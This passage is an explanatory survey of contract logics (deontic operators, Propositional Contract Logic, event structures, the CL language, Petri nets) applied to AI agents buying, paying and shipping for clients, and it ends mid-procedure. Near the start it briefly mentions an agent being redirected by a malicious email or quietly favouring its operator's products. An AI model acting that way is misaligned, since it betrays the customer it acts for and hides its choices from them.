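# Contract logics as a way to specify and verify the obligations of AI agents acting for contracting parties

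## What is a contract logic, and what would an AI agent need from one?

A contract logic is a formal language, with rules of inference, for stating the clauses of a contract and deriving what follows from them. Users write promises, duties, permissions and prohibitions as formulas, and a program checks whether the clauses are consistent and determines who owes what and who is at fault after a breach. The field draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and on the methods computer scientists use to verify software. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Much of the work on contract logics dates from the 2000s and 2010s, when researchers had in mind web services, which are programs that offer and buy services from one another over the internet.

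AI agents give these logics a new use. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and takes actions through tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes how such agents now send documents, make payments and book services for people and companies. An agent receives its instructions, policies and the terms of a deal as text, which does not guarantee that it will comply. It may make a mistake, be redirected by a malicious email, or favour the products of the company that runs it, and the customer often cannot inspect how it chooses. People who deal through agents therefore need terms they can rely on without trusting one another's software.

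A small sale shows what such terms involve. Bartoletti and Zunino (2010), in *A Calculus of Contracting Processes*, gave it a client, a seller and a bank. Here each of them acts through an AI agent, and each agent makes one promise:

- The client's agent will click "pay" if the seller's agent ships the item.
- The seller's agent will ship the item if it gets the money.
- The bank's agent will transfer the money if the client's agent clicks "pay".

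The sale involves a bank because neither the buyer nor the seller wants to perform first. A seller who ships first may never be paid, and a buyer who pays first may never receive the goods. *An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (Bonifacio and Della Mura, 2018) starts from this problem in a longer sales contract with a buyer, a seller, a bank and a carrier.

It seems the three agents can keep all their promises together if one clicks, one transfers and one ships. But each promise depends on another, so a literal-minded reader could object that nobody has yet made an unconditional promise.

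The promises don't conflict as they stand. But the bank in Bonifacio and Della Mura's example also has an internal rule against paying the seller before the buyer confirms delivery. If the bank's agent is given that rule too, then once the client's agent clicks "pay", the bank's agent is both required to transfer the money and forbidden to do so.

Two other questions are who must act now and who is at fault if the deal fails. The first depends on a detail of wording. "If it gets the money" may mean that the seller's agent ships after the money arrives, or that it ships as soon as somebody has promised the money. The answer affects who is at fault. Suppose the client's agent clicks and nothing else happens. If the seller's agent was entitled to wait for the money, the bank's agent is at fault, because its condition came true and it did nothing. Bartoletti and Zunino wanted a program to settle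 such disputes because legal action makes little sense over small sums, which are mostly what a shopping agent spends.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logicians write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p", P(p) for "it is permitted that p" and F(p) for "it is forbidden that p". Standard deontic logic, the system that most later work either extends or attacks, takes O as basic and defines the other two from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out:

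P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

F(p) = O(¬p)

An act is permitted when there is no duty to refrain from it, and forbidden when there is such a duty. The system adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. First, if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q). For example, if it ought to be that shipping comes with an invoice, and the seller ought to ship, then the seller ought to send an invoice. Second, if O(p), then not O(¬p), so duties never contradict each other. Many authors call this axiom D. Third, whatever is provable is obligatory, which is a technical convenience that few logicians defend on its merits. The system does not let us infer p from O(p), because people sometimes break their obligations.

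Logicians usually explain O through possible worlds, which are ways things might go. Some of these worlds are acceptable, and O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable one. At least one world must be acceptable.

The standard definitions fit contracts badly in places, most clearly for permission. Suppose the client's agent may cancel before shipment. By the standard definition, this means only that it has no duty not to cancel, so a seller's agent that ignores every cancellation message has done nothing wrong. Pace and Schapachnik (2012), in *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems*, argue that a clause permitting a bank customer to withdraw cash also binds the bank, which must not refuse or hinder the withdrawal. They attach a party to each operator and count a permission as violated when the other party leaves no opportunity to use it.

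Another oddity is Ross's paradox. The standard rules derive O(ship or burn) from O(ship), because the seller ships or burns the item in every world where the seller ships it. This inference is harmless to a logician who remembers that O(ship) still holds, but less so in a list of duties that an agent receives from a program. Prisacariu and Schneider designed the language in *A Formal Language for Electronic Contracts* to block it. They apply O, P and F to actions rather than states of affairs, and they keep prohibition as the negation of permission but do not define obligation and permission in terms of each other.

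### Duties that begin with a breach

The worst trouble comes from clauses about what happens when somebody breaks a clause. Deontic logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and contracts abound in things that look like them: refunds, late fees, damages. Roderick Chisholm published the problem in 1963. Here it is with the seller's agent:

1. The seller's agent ought to ship. O(ship)
2. It ought to be that if the agent ships, it gives no refund. O(ship → ¬refund)
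3. If the agent does not ship, it ought to give a refund. ¬ship → O(refund)
4. The agent does not ship. ¬ship

Lines 1 and 2 give O(¬refund), and lines 3 and 4 give O(refund). Axiom D rules out having both, even though any shop might trade on these terms and they don't seem contradictory.

Rewriting the lines does not help much, because it makes one of the clauses redundant. Writing line 3 as O(¬ship → refund) removes the contradiction, but the new line already follows from line 1. The agent ships in every acceptable world, so any statement about what happens if it doesn't ship is trivially true there. By the same reasoning, line 1 also implies O(¬ship → send the client a piano). If line 2 is instead written as ship → O(¬refund), it follows from the fact that the agent did not ship.

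Few logicians solve the problem by giving up axiom D, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why. The two opposed duties remain, and in any logic that keeps the other standard principles, a single pair of opposed duties makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden. The agent also has a duty to both ship and refund, even though no shop offered that combination.

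The difficulty arises because acceptable worlds contain no breaches, so they can't show how to repair one. Many logicians therefore add a conditional operator, O(refund | ¬ship), which is true when the best of the worlds without shipment all include a refund. They then need to say when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. One common answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this happens once the condition holds and nobody can change it any more. This suits commerce well. The agent must ship until the shipping deadline. If it misses the deadline, the failure can't be changed and the agent must refund instead, so the two duties are never in force at the same time.

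Timing does not resolve every case, though, because some duties apply at the same moment as the breach that triggers them, so no deadline can separate the two. In James Forrester's 1984 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, Doe must not kill his mother, but if he does, he must do it gently. A commercial equivalent would be a rule that the bank's agent must not pass on the client's card details, but must encrypt them if it does.

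*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) separates contrary-to-duty obligations, which are in force whenever the opposite of some duty holds, from compensatory ones, which arise from a violation and make up for it. Most contract clauses are of the second, easier kind, such as a clause requiring a refund. *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* likewise treats a contract as a series of states, in which the secondary duty takes effect once the primary one has failed. Prisacariu and Schneider make the reparation part of the obligation itself, because they think a contract whose clauses nobody could violate would be useless.

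A contract logic must also distinguish a breach from an exception. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses the example of a rule that forbids fences around houses. Owning a dog overrides the rule, while someone who simply breaks it must at least have a white fence. If the sale had included a clause releasing the seller during a postal strike, failing to ship during a strike would not have been a breach. A program that treated it as a breach would order a penalty the seller did not owe.

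### Two families of contract logic

Contract logics come in two broad families, and the difference lies in what the author of a contract writes down.

In one family of contract logics, the drafter writes promises and the logic derives the duties. The seller's clause is "I ship, provided that somebody promises me the money", where a special connective called contractual implication expresses "provided that". The clause has no operator for "must"; the duty to ship follows from the seller's promise together with the client's and the bank's. Bartoletti and Zunino's logic belongs to this family, which researchers are still extending. *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* (2024) handles quantities of goods and finds fair agreements by solving linear equations under inequalities that express fairness.

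In the other family, the contract's author writes the duties directly, with O, P and F. The seller's clause becomes "the seller must ship after payment, and must refund if it does not". Prisacariu and Schneider's language CL is the usual reference point. Bonifacio and Della Mura's tool works on a version of CL that also records who must act and towards whom.

Which kind of contract logic AI agents need depends on how far the deal has got. When three agents each make a conditional offer, they need to find out whether they have a deal, and promise-based logics are designed for that. Once they have a document full of duties, bans and penalties, contradictions between clauses are the bigger concern, and logics with explicit operators are more useful. The sale needs both kinds of logic. *An event-based model for contracts* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) handles promises that depend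 on each other in a circle but leaves conflicts to later work.

Neither family is a finished technology. In *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*, Hvitved listed 16 requirements for a contract formalism and found that most earlier research lacked a precise semantics, an exact mathematical account of what its formulas mean. Mathur (2019) reproduces Hvitved's comparison of eight formalisms in *Literature Review*. Only two, including CL, combined a model, a language and a formal semantics, and none fully met the requirement to assign blame.

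*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) excludes smart contracts from its review because they are in effect executable program code, so checking one is more like checking a program than checking an agreement.

### Who is bound, and when the checks take place

A formula such as O(seller, ship) contains the name of a participant, which is whoever the formal contract gives as the doer of an action. The logic itself does not settle whether "seller" stands for a shop or for the shop's software. In the running example the AI agents do the clicking, shipping and transferring. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. A party is a person or organisation whom the contract legally binds, so the parties here are the client, the shop and the bank. (Bartoletti and Zunino use "principal" differently, for whoever issues a contract.)

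This distinction matters after a breach. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person liable for the breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme in which a principal can hand an obligation to an agent and explicitly record the transfer, while legal responsibility stays with the legal entity. So a proof that "the seller's agent owes a refund" identifies who has to act, but finding who has to pay damages takes a further step.

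A contract logic also needs to record who issued each promise. In *Security issues in contract-based computing*, Bartoletti and Zunino imagine a fraudster who promises that Bob will pay for a diamond if the seller ships it to the fraudster's address. If the logic combines this promise with the seller's standing offer without recording who made each, it derives a duty for Bob to pay. When each promise is labelled with its issuer, anyone can see that the fraudster, not Bob, promised that Bob would pay.

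A contract logic can be useful before signing, during performance and after a failure. Before signing, a program can look for contradictions, list what each signatory would owe and identify superfluous clauses, which are the aims of analysis in Schneider's *Specification and Analysis of e-Contracts* (2008). This is the best time to discover that the bank's promise conflicts with its internal rule. During performance, a runtime monitor reads the trace, the sequence of actions, as it is recorded. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this with an AI agent's tool calls and classifies each contract as idle, active or failed. A customer's request for a refund, for instance, can create a new obligation during performance. After a failure, Bartoletti and Zunino's "automated judge" compares the duties that follow from the promises with evidence of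 what happened. If the seller owed a shipment and the evidence shows that no parcel left, the judge can identify the seller as the party at fault. These uses show the parties what the contract requires but do not by themselves make an agent comply.

It also rests on assumptions that the logics' designers seldom argue for. Some are visible in the definition of a contract that Bartoletti and colleagues give: a finite set of events, a finite set of participants, and a function that assigns each event to exactly one participant. Mathur adds the demand that the formal version mean the same as the original wording. Altogether, the logics take five things for granted:

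- The contract has a finite list of actions, complete before anyone starts to perform it.
- Each action has one known doer.
- The participants stay the same from signing to the end.
- Every clause has a settled meaning, on which all the participants agree.
- Whoever checks the contract can observe every event that bears on it.

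## How can promises that depend on each other all take effect?

If we grant those assumptions, the sale comes down to three events. *Click* means that the client's agent clicks "pay", *pay* that the bank's agent transfers the money, and *ship* that the seller's agent ships the item. The obvious way to write the promises is with the "if ... then" of ordinary logic:

- Client's agent: ship → click
- Bank's agent: click → pay
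- Seller's agent: pay → ship

These formulas do not produce a deal. An ordinary implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. If nobody clicks, pays or ships, all three first parts are false, so all three formulas are true. Agents that never acted would keep every promise, so no sound rule of inference can derive click, pay or ship from these clauses. On this reading, the literal-minded reader is right that nobody has promised anything.

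One remedy is for one agent to promise its act unconditionally. If the client's agent promises to click, then pay follows from click, and ship follows from pay. But the client's agent is now bound to click even if the other two withdraw. *A Logic for Contracts* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2009) points out that one unconditional promise may not be enough either. Suppose each agent requires the acts of both others, so that the client's clause is (pay ∧ ship) → click and the other two clauses have the same form. If the client's agent clicks anyway, the other clauses reduce to ship → pay and pay → ship, which still depend on each other, so neither takes effect.

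### A second kind of implication

Bartoletti and Zunino keep ordinary implication in their Propositional Contract Logic (PCL) and add contractual implication, ↠. The clause "ship ↠ click" means "I promise to click, provided that somebody promises to ship". Three axioms govern the new connective, with ⊤ standing for a statement that is always true:

- Zero: ⊤ ↠ ⊤
- Fix: (p ↠ p) → p
- PrePost: (p′ → p) → ((p ↠ q) → ((q → q′) → (p′ ↠ q′)))

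Zero is a formality, while PrePost lets us strengthen the condition of a promise or weaken what it promises. If an airline offers a flight and a free drink in return for payment, we can use PrePost to derive an offer of just the flight for the same payment, which matches the request of a customer who asked only for the flight.

Fix is mainly what allows promises that depend on each other to take effect. In ordinary logic p → p is a truism, but under Fix a promise to do p provided that p is promised counts as a promise to do p. This is a stipulation about how to read promises, so an agent that issued "I will ship if I ship" would be bound to ship even if it wasn't serious. In practice such a clause appears when each promise in a chain depends on the next and the last depends on the first.

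The derivation first requires proving that a contractual implication always yields the corresponding ordinary one. If the bank's clause, click ↠ pay, holds and click is true, then pay → click is also true because its second part is. PrePost then turns click ↠ pay into pay ↠ pay, and Fix gives pay. So click ↠ pay implies click → pay, and the same argument works for any other clause.

Now start from the three promises ship ↠ click, click ↠ pay and pay ↠ ship:

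1. click → pay, from the bank's clause.
2. pay → ship, from the seller's clause.
3. click → ship, from steps 1 and 2.
4. click ↠ click, from the client's clause. Step 3 and PrePost let us replace its condition, ship, with click.
5. click, by Fix.
6. pay, from steps 5 and 1.
7. ship, from steps 6 and 2.

This proof uses the bank's and the seller's clauses only as ordinary implications, so the promises in a simple circle all take effect if just one participant uses ↠. Bartoletti and Zunino show that when every participant requires all the others to act, at least n − 1 of the n participants must use it.

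### Why the logic drops the law of excluded middle

PCL extends intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic because it lacks the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false (p ∨ ¬p). The connective would be useless if PCL extended classical logic instead.

To see why, take the client's clause, ship ↠ click, on its own. Suppose the client's agent does not click. Then click → ship is true because click is false. PrePost then gives click ↠ click, and Fix gives click, which contradicts the supposition. With excluded middle we could conclude that the client's agent clicks even though no seller has promised anything, so "I will pay provided that you ship" would mean the same as "I will pay".

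Intuitionistic logic blocks only the last step. Adding ¬click to the client's lone clause still makes the premises inconsistent. A program built on the logic that took "the client never clicked" as a premise would therefore report the client at fault over a deal that never existed. It is safer to derive the duties from the promises first and then compare them with the record. Bartoletti and Zunino prove that formulas without negation or the always-false statement ⊥ never lead to a contradiction, and that ↠ is not shorthand for any combination of the ordinary intuitionistic connectives.

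PCL is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is provable. Every provable formula has a proof built only from the formula's own parts, so the program has a finite space to search, though that space can be very large. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Plain intuitionistic logic is already PSPACE-complete, so the new connective doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

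In return, the full logic can handle promises with alternatives. In one of Bartoletti and Zunino's examples, the bank first reserves the buyer's money (lock) and may later release it (unlock):

- Buyer: (send ∨ unlock) ↠ (lock ∧ offer)
- Seller: offer ↠ ((lock → send) ∨ abort)
- Bank: (lock ∧ abort) ↠ unlock

Here the buyer will reserve the money and make an offer, provided that either the seller sends the item or the bank unlocks the money. The seller will consider the offer and then either send the item, if the money is reserved, or abort. In the logic, the three clauses together imply send ∨ (abort ∧ unlock). The buyer therefore gets either the item or the money back, but the proof doesn't determine which.

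### Acting after, and acting on credit

The proof for the simple sale ends with a flat list of things the agents have promised. An agent also needs to know whether it may wait for the others. The event-based model of Bartoletti and colleagues makes the difference explicit with two relations between a set of events D and a single event e:

- D ⊢ e means that e may happen after every event in D has happened.
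- D ⊩ e means that e may also happen "on credit", before the events in D, on the promise that they will happen at some point.

If D enables an event in either sense, so does any set that contains D. Each participant has goals, which are sets of events that would satisfy it. Once a participant has reached a goal, further events never undo it.

A configuration is a set of events in which every credit has been repaid. More exactly, a set C is a configuration if we can put its events in an order e₀, ..., eₙ such that, for every eᵢ,

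{e₀, ..., eᵢ₋₁} ⊢ eᵢ or C ⊩ eᵢ.

Either the earlier events enable eᵢ in the ordinary way, or the whole set, including later events, enables it on credit. An agreement is a configuration that meets every participant's goals.

Let the client's goal be ship, the seller's pay and the bank's click. Three versions of the sale then come out as follows.

| Who acts on credit | Clauses | Agreement | Possible orders |
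|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | ship ⊢ click, click ⊢ pay, pay ⊢ ship | None | None |
| The client's agent | ship ⊩ click, click ⊢ pay, pay ⊢ ship | {click, pay, ship} | click, pay, ship |
| All three agents | ship ⊩ click, click ⊩ pay, pay ⊩ ship | {click, pay, ship} | All six |

If all three agents wait, no event can come first, so the only configuration is the empty set, which satisfies nobody. If only the client's agent acts on credit, it can click first because the complete set contains ship. The bank's agent then pays, and the seller's agent ships. If all three act on credit, any of them can start. The seller's phrase "if it gets the money" can mean pay ⊢ ship, as in the second version, or pay ⊩ ship, as in the third. Both readings allow a deal as long as the client's agent is willing to click on credit.

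Bartoletti and colleagues relate this model to the logic by translating each ⊢ into an ordinary implication and each ⊩ into a contractual one, and by labeling each promise with the participant who makes it. They prove that an event belongs to some configuration of the model exactly when the corresponding atom is provable in the logic. The rule for using a contractual implication illustrates the link. To derive q from either p → q or p ↠ q, we must prove p, but with p ↠ q we may assume q while doing so. This assumption corresponds to doing q on credit in the model.

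Configurations alone are a poor guide to timing, since the last two versions of the sale have the same ones. Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues prove in *Models of Circular Causality* that any set of clauses can be replaced by one that uses only ⊩ and has exactly the same configurations. To learn when to move, an agent needs the clauses themselves or the orders of events they allow.

### Computing the largest configuration

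If no event excludes another, any two configurations can be merged by taking the events of the first in order and then those of the second, skipping repeats. The merged configuration still enables every event that either one enabled on credit, so there is a single largest configuration. Adding events never undoes a goal that has been met, so an agreement exists exactly when the largest configuration meets every party's goal.

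The definition suggests a way to find it, which is to start with too much and discard what cannot be justified:

1. Let X be the set of all events.
2. Collect the events that X enables on credit.
3. Add any event that the collection enables through ⊢, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
4. If the collection equals X, stop. Otherwise, make the collection the new X and go back to step 2.

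The procedure never discards an event that belongs to a configuration. If X contains a configuration C, then X enables on credit every event that C enables on credit, and step 3 adds the rest of C in C's own order. When the procedure stops, the remaining events form a configuration, because listing the events from step 2 and then those from step 3 gives an order that satisfies the definition.

In the version where only the client's agent acts on credit, step 2 collects click, step 3 adds pay and ship, and the procedure stops after one pass. If the bank's agent withdraws its promise, the first pass still collects click, because ship is in X, but nothing enables pay any longer, so ship drops out as well. On the second pass X contains only click. Since ship is no longer in X, click is dropped too, and the result is the empty set. The client's agent therefore owes nothing, whereas it would still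 owe the click if it had promised it outright.

Suppose a contract has n events and its clauses have total length m. With standard methods, one pass takes time roughly proportional to m. Every pass except the last removes at least one event, so there are at most n passes and the total time is on the order of n × m. Bartoletti and colleagues give essentially this algorithm and the same limit on the number of passes. A contract with a thousand events and clauses of total length ten thousand would need about ten million elementary steps, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second.

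This is consistent with the PSPACE result because the fast procedure covers only clauses in which a list of events enables a single event, with no "or" in what anyone promises, no negation and no promises inside promises. All three clauses of the simple sale have that form, but the version with reserved money does not.

### When one event rules out another

Many contracts contain events that exclude each other. For example, a seller with one lamp left can ship it to only one of two clients. Logicians write a # b when a and b cannot both happen, and no configuration may contain both. A configuration in which the first client gets the lamp cannot merge with one in which the second client does, so there is no longer a single largest configuration for the procedure to find.

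Deciding whether any configuration contains a given event becomes much harder. It is NP-complete, which can be shown by turning the standard satisfiability problem into a contract. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables meets a list of conditions, each of the form "x is true or y is false or ...". In the contract, each variable has two events, "true" and "false", which exclude each other and which may each happen at any time. Each condition has an event that any one of its alternatives enables, and a goal event requires all the condition events. Some configuration contains the goal exactly when the original problem has a solution.

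So a method that was fast on all such contracts would also solve satisfiability quickly, and nobody has found such a method. The problem is no harder than satisfiability, because a proposed configuration is easy to check by looking for excluded pairs and then running steps 2 and 3 once inside the set. None of this involves credit, so the difficulty comes from the choices alone.

The result is less of a problem for the small deals that shopping agents make. With k pairs of mutually excluding events, a program can try every way of dropping one event from each pair and run the fast procedure on what remains, which takes at most 2ᵏ runs. Ten pairs require at most 1,024 runs, but sixty would make this method infeasible. PCL does not provide a shortcut. Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues translate excluding events into PCL in *Circular causality in event structures*, but their theorem only tests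 whether a given set of events is a configuration, so someone still has to propose the set.

Events that exclude each other also cause a problem that more computing power would not fix. Suppose that, once the money arrives, the seller's agent may ship the item or send a store voucher, but not both. The set {click, pay, ship} is still a configuration and still meets every goal. Yet if the client's agent performs click on credit, the seller's agent can send the voucher and leave the client without the item, without breaking any promise. In *Contract agreements via logic*, Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013) analyse a two-party contract of this shape and conclude that it admits no agreement, a result that requires a stricter definition of agreement.

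### Agreement as a game

Their definition treats the contract as a game in which events are the participants' moves. A strategy tells a participant which of its events to perform after each possible history. A participant that has kept its own promises wins if it reaches its goals with all its credits repaid, or if another participant breaks a promise. A contract admits an agreement when every participant has a strategy that wins whatever the others do. In the voucher case, the client's agent has no such strategy. If it clicks, the seller's agent can send the voucher, and if it waits, nothing happens.

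When no events exclude each other and the goals don't depend on the order of events, the logic again determines whether the game has an agreement. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when the provable atoms satisfy everybody's goals. They also show how to derive a strategy from the proofs, since participants can safely act in the order in which a proof can establish the atoms. In the second version of the sale, every proof has to start from click, so the client's agent should click at once and the bank's agent should wait for that click.

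In this game, a client whose parcel never arrives still wins if the seller's agent is at fault, because the model leaves compensation to an outside judge. The game is meant to find strategies that work even when others cheat, so it gives no reason to expect that the seller's agent will perform.

The game also doesn't model time. It excludes runs in which a willing participant is forever prevented from acting, so promised events happen eventually, but a parcel that takes nine years to arrive still satisfies *ship*. Bartoletti and colleagues mention deadlines as a possible extension.

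The formulas also omit prices unless somebody adds them. The atom *pay* carries no amount, so the proof is the same whether a lamp sells for 20 euros or 2,000. A drafter could create a separate event for each price, but a program could still check only whether the buyer's and seller's events match, not whether the price is good. The program establishes that the promises can all take effect together and that they cover whatever goals the drafter wrote down.

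### A fair swap that leaves somebody short

A participant may also find itself in a deal it never agreed to. In *A Theory of Agreements and Protection*, Bartoletti, Cimoli and Zunino consider a dishonest broker who matches contracts. If the client's agent has promised unconditionally to click, the broker can pair it with a fake shop that promises nothing. The agent must then click, and the client loses the money even though the shop has broken no promise. A contract protects a participant if the participant has a way to avoid losing no matter which contracts the broker combines with it.

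They prove that, without credit, protection and agreement cannot both be guaranteed in a large class of deals, those with finite lists of offers and requests where nobody can get what they want unless everybody gives something. In every successful run, some participant at some point has handed over everything it offered but has not yet received everything it asked for, which leaves it unprotected. The argument resembles the known proof that two strangers cannot exchange goods fairly without a trusted third party. Clauses with ⊩ remove the obstacle because whoever goes first does so only in return for a binding promise. But in the meantime that participant holds only a claim against whoever defaults, and the claim's value depends on the judge's power to enforce it.

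Even with contractual implication, a participant can choose its conditions badly. Bartoletti and Zunino tell of a group of cutlery retailers at dinner who may not eat until each has a complete set. Take three of them. The first has only knives, the second only forks and the third only spoons, and each has three pieces. The first retailer offers the second a straight swap, a knife for a fork:

- First retailer: fork from the second ↠ knife to the second
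- Second retailer: knife from the first ↠ fork to the first

The clauses match, and the swap goes through on equal terms. Then the third retailer makes the same kind of swap with the second, a spoon for a fork. The second retailer now has a knife, a fork and a spoon and can start eating, but the first has only a knife and a fork, and nobody has promised it a spoon.

The logic worked correctly, but the first retailer made its promise conditional on a single fork when it wanted a full set. Under a safer clause, it promises a knife to each of the others if it receives a complete set. If all three retailers issue clauses of this kind, the logic shows that all of them can eat, because each one's condition follows from what the other two promise. However, a single retailer who refuses to sign can stop the whole exchange, whereas the bilateral swaps fed one person. A client's agent that books a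 flight from one seller and a hotel from another faces the same choice. With two separate deals it may end up with a flight but no room, and with a joint condition it may end up with no trip.

Better conditions don't always help. One of Bartoletti and colleagues' counterexamples can be written as a price list. A shop has one printer, one pack of paper and one ink cartridge. It asks one payment for the printer and paper, a second for the paper and ink, and a third for the printer and ink. A buyer who makes the first two payments is entitled to all three items. The shop then hands over the printer and ink without receiving the third payment, so it loses by its own list. No set of clauses, with or without credit, could protect the shop and still let it reach a deal. The overlapping offers cause the problem, so the shop would have to rewrite its price list.

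### Tracking what has been spent

PCL has another blind spot, which matters to anyone buying from several sellers. Once the logic has established a fact, it can use that fact any number of times. Suppose a client's agent promises one payment provided that it gets both a lamp and a desk, while the lamp seller and the desk seller each promise to ship after "the payment". In symbols:

- Client: (lamp ∧ desk) ↠ pay
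- Lamp seller: pay → lamp
- Desk seller: pay → desk

The logic derives all three events. A single payment has paid for two items, because the formulas do not record that the lamp seller has already taken the money.

Petri nets keep that record. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that take tokens from some places and put them in others, so each token can be used only once. In an ordinary net, a transition cannot fire until its tokens are there, and two parties who each wait for the other are deadlocked. Bartoletti, Cimoli and Pinna (2013), in *Lending Petri nets and contracts*, allow certain places to lend tokens they don't have. The count in such a place goes below zero, and the state is "honoured" only when no place has a negative count. In the sale, the client's agent would click by borrowing a token from the place that the shipment is due to fill, and the shipment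 would replace it.

They translate contracts in the simple fragment of PCL into such nets. A contract admits an agreement exactly when its net can always reach a state in which all debts are paid and all goals met, whatever has happened so far. The translation still allows double spending. In the later construction that Bartoletti and colleagues describe, a payment produces a separate token for each clause that depends on it, so the net agrees with the logic. To catch the problem with the lamp and the desk, somebody has to draw the net directly, with one token for the money. One of the two sellers then takes the token, and the net never reaches a state in which the client's debt is settled.

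All of these methods analyze a contract and leave the participants to act on the result. *Automata for Specifying and Orchestrating Service Contracts* (Basile, Degano and Ferrari, 2016) also builds a coordinator. It describes each service as an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted steps, in which every step is a request or an offer. A program combines the diagrams and examines the possible runs. A run is in agreement if a matching offer meets each request at once, and in weak agreement if the offer may come earlier or later, which allows for circular promises.

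A combined contract often has some runs that succeed and others that fail. For the stricter kind of agreement, Basile and colleagues use a technique from control theory to compute an orchestrator, a program that directs the services and blocks any step from which they could no longer succeed. They use the same analysis to identify the participants whose steps would cause the failure. For weak agreement, they use linear programming, treating requests and offers as flows through a network.

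This method suits the voucher case well. Sending the voucher leaves the client's request for the item unanswered, so an orchestrator would block that step and leave only shipment. However, the orchestrator needs the complete diagram of every service in advance, and every action has to pass through it. If the seller's agent does nothing once the voucher is blocked, the client still has no item.

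## How can conflicting duties be found before a contract is signed?

The methods for finding an agreement can't detect conflicting duties. In Propositional Contract Logic, formulas without negation or ⊥ never contradict each other, however many promises an agent makes. Marking two events as mutually exclusive limits which deals are possible, but it doesn't let a drafter write that an agent must not do something.

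Many conflicts come from rules that forbid an action. Suppose the seller's agent has promised to ship once the money arrives, but the shop's policy forbids shipping after a fraud alert. Both rules make sense, but if the money and an alert arrive together, the agent has to break one of them. A program can find this conflict in advance only if its language can express a ban.

### Duties and bans in CL

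CL, the language that Prisacariu and Schneider designed for electronic contracts, has five main kinds of clause:

- O(a) else C: the participant must do a. If it doesn't, the reparation C takes effect.
- F(a) else C: the participant must not do a. If it does, C takes effect.
- P(a): the participant may do a.
- [a]C: if a happens, C applies from the next step. If a doesn't happen, the clause asks for nothing.
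- C ∧ D: both clauses apply.

An airline's rule that travellers must keep their luggage within the weight limit or pay extra can be written as [checkIn](O(withinWeightLimit) else O(pay)), where O(pay) is the reparation. CL writes the reparation as a subscript instead of using "else". If a duty or ban has no reparation, ⊥ takes the reparation's place. Nothing can satisfy ⊥, so a breach of that duty or ban is final.

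Actions can be compound. In CL, a & b means that a and b happen at once, a ; b means that b follows a, and a + b means that one or the other happens. Conditions can also use repetition, written a*, and "anything except a". The symbol 1 stands for any action, so [1*]C means that C applies at every step.

CL represents time only as a sequence of steps, and each duty falls due at the next step. The clause [paid]O(ship) therefore covers only money that arrives in the first step. The clause that requires shipping whenever the money arrives is [1\*][paid]O(ship).

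Drafters who use a language like this one must settle questions that ordinary wording leaves open. Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, imagine a share contract between John and Peter. In one version, either John will have a duty to sell 100 shares at a dollar each or he will have a duty to sell 50 at the market price. In the other, John has a single duty, which he can meet by making either sale. They suggest that Peter chooses in the first version and John in the second, though they admit this reading is debatable. CL uses ⊕ for a choice between duties and + for a choice inside a single duty. Someone drafting a clause that the seller's agent "must ship or refund" has to choose between the same two meanings.

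When a duty covers a sequence of actions, it can be unclear when a breach occurs. In another of Pace and Schneider's examples, John has a legal duty to submit one form on Monday and a second on Tuesday, with an exception if officials prevent him. He spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him just after midnight. His lawyer argues that officials stopped him from completing the sequence. Pace and Schneider propose that a contract fails as soon as nobody can satisfy it any longer, which puts John in breach on Monday. CL gives the same result, because it treats O(a ; b) as a duty to do a and, once a has happened, a duty to do b.

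### What counts as a conflict

Fenech, Pace and Schneider distinguish four kinds of conflict in *Automatic Conflict Detection on Contracts*. As before, a # b means that a and b can't happen together.

| Clauses in force together | Example |
|---|---|
| O(a) and F(a) | The agent must ship and must not ship |
| P(a) and F(a) | The client may cancel and must not cancel |
| O(a) and O(b), with a # b | The agent must ship the lamp and must keep it in stock |
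| P(a) and O(b), with a # b | The agent may keep the lamp in stock and must ship it |

Only conflicts between two duties, or between a duty and a ban, force somebody to break a clause. A client who may cancel and must not cancel can comply by not cancelling, but the drafter has still made a mistake. The program would miss this mistake if it only looked for situations in which every move breaks the contract. Reparations would also hide conflicts from such a search. If every breach carries a fine, an agent that must both ship and not ship can always satisfy the contract by paying the fine.

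The definition is rather broad, though. Its formal version also treats two permissions for incompatible actions as a conflict. A clause that lets the client pay by card or by bank transfer would therefore trigger a warning if the drafter had declared the two incompatible, even though the client only needs to use one. Fenech and colleagues also see a conflict when an agent must do b or c and must not do b, although it could comply by doing c. Bonifacio and Della Mura treat this combination as harmless, which seems the better reading. Such a warning is a reason to reread the clauses, but it doesn't prove that compliance is impossible.

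### Following the contract step by step

The detection method of Fenech and colleagues works out everything that could still apply after each possible step:

1. Take the whole contract as the first state.
2. For every set of actions that could happen together, calculate which clause is left over afterwards.
3. Make each new leftover clause a state, and draw an arrow to it. If an existing state already has the same clause, draw the arrow there instead.
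4. Label each state with the duties, permissions and bans in force there.
5. Repeat for every new state until no more appear, then look for states whose labels conflict.

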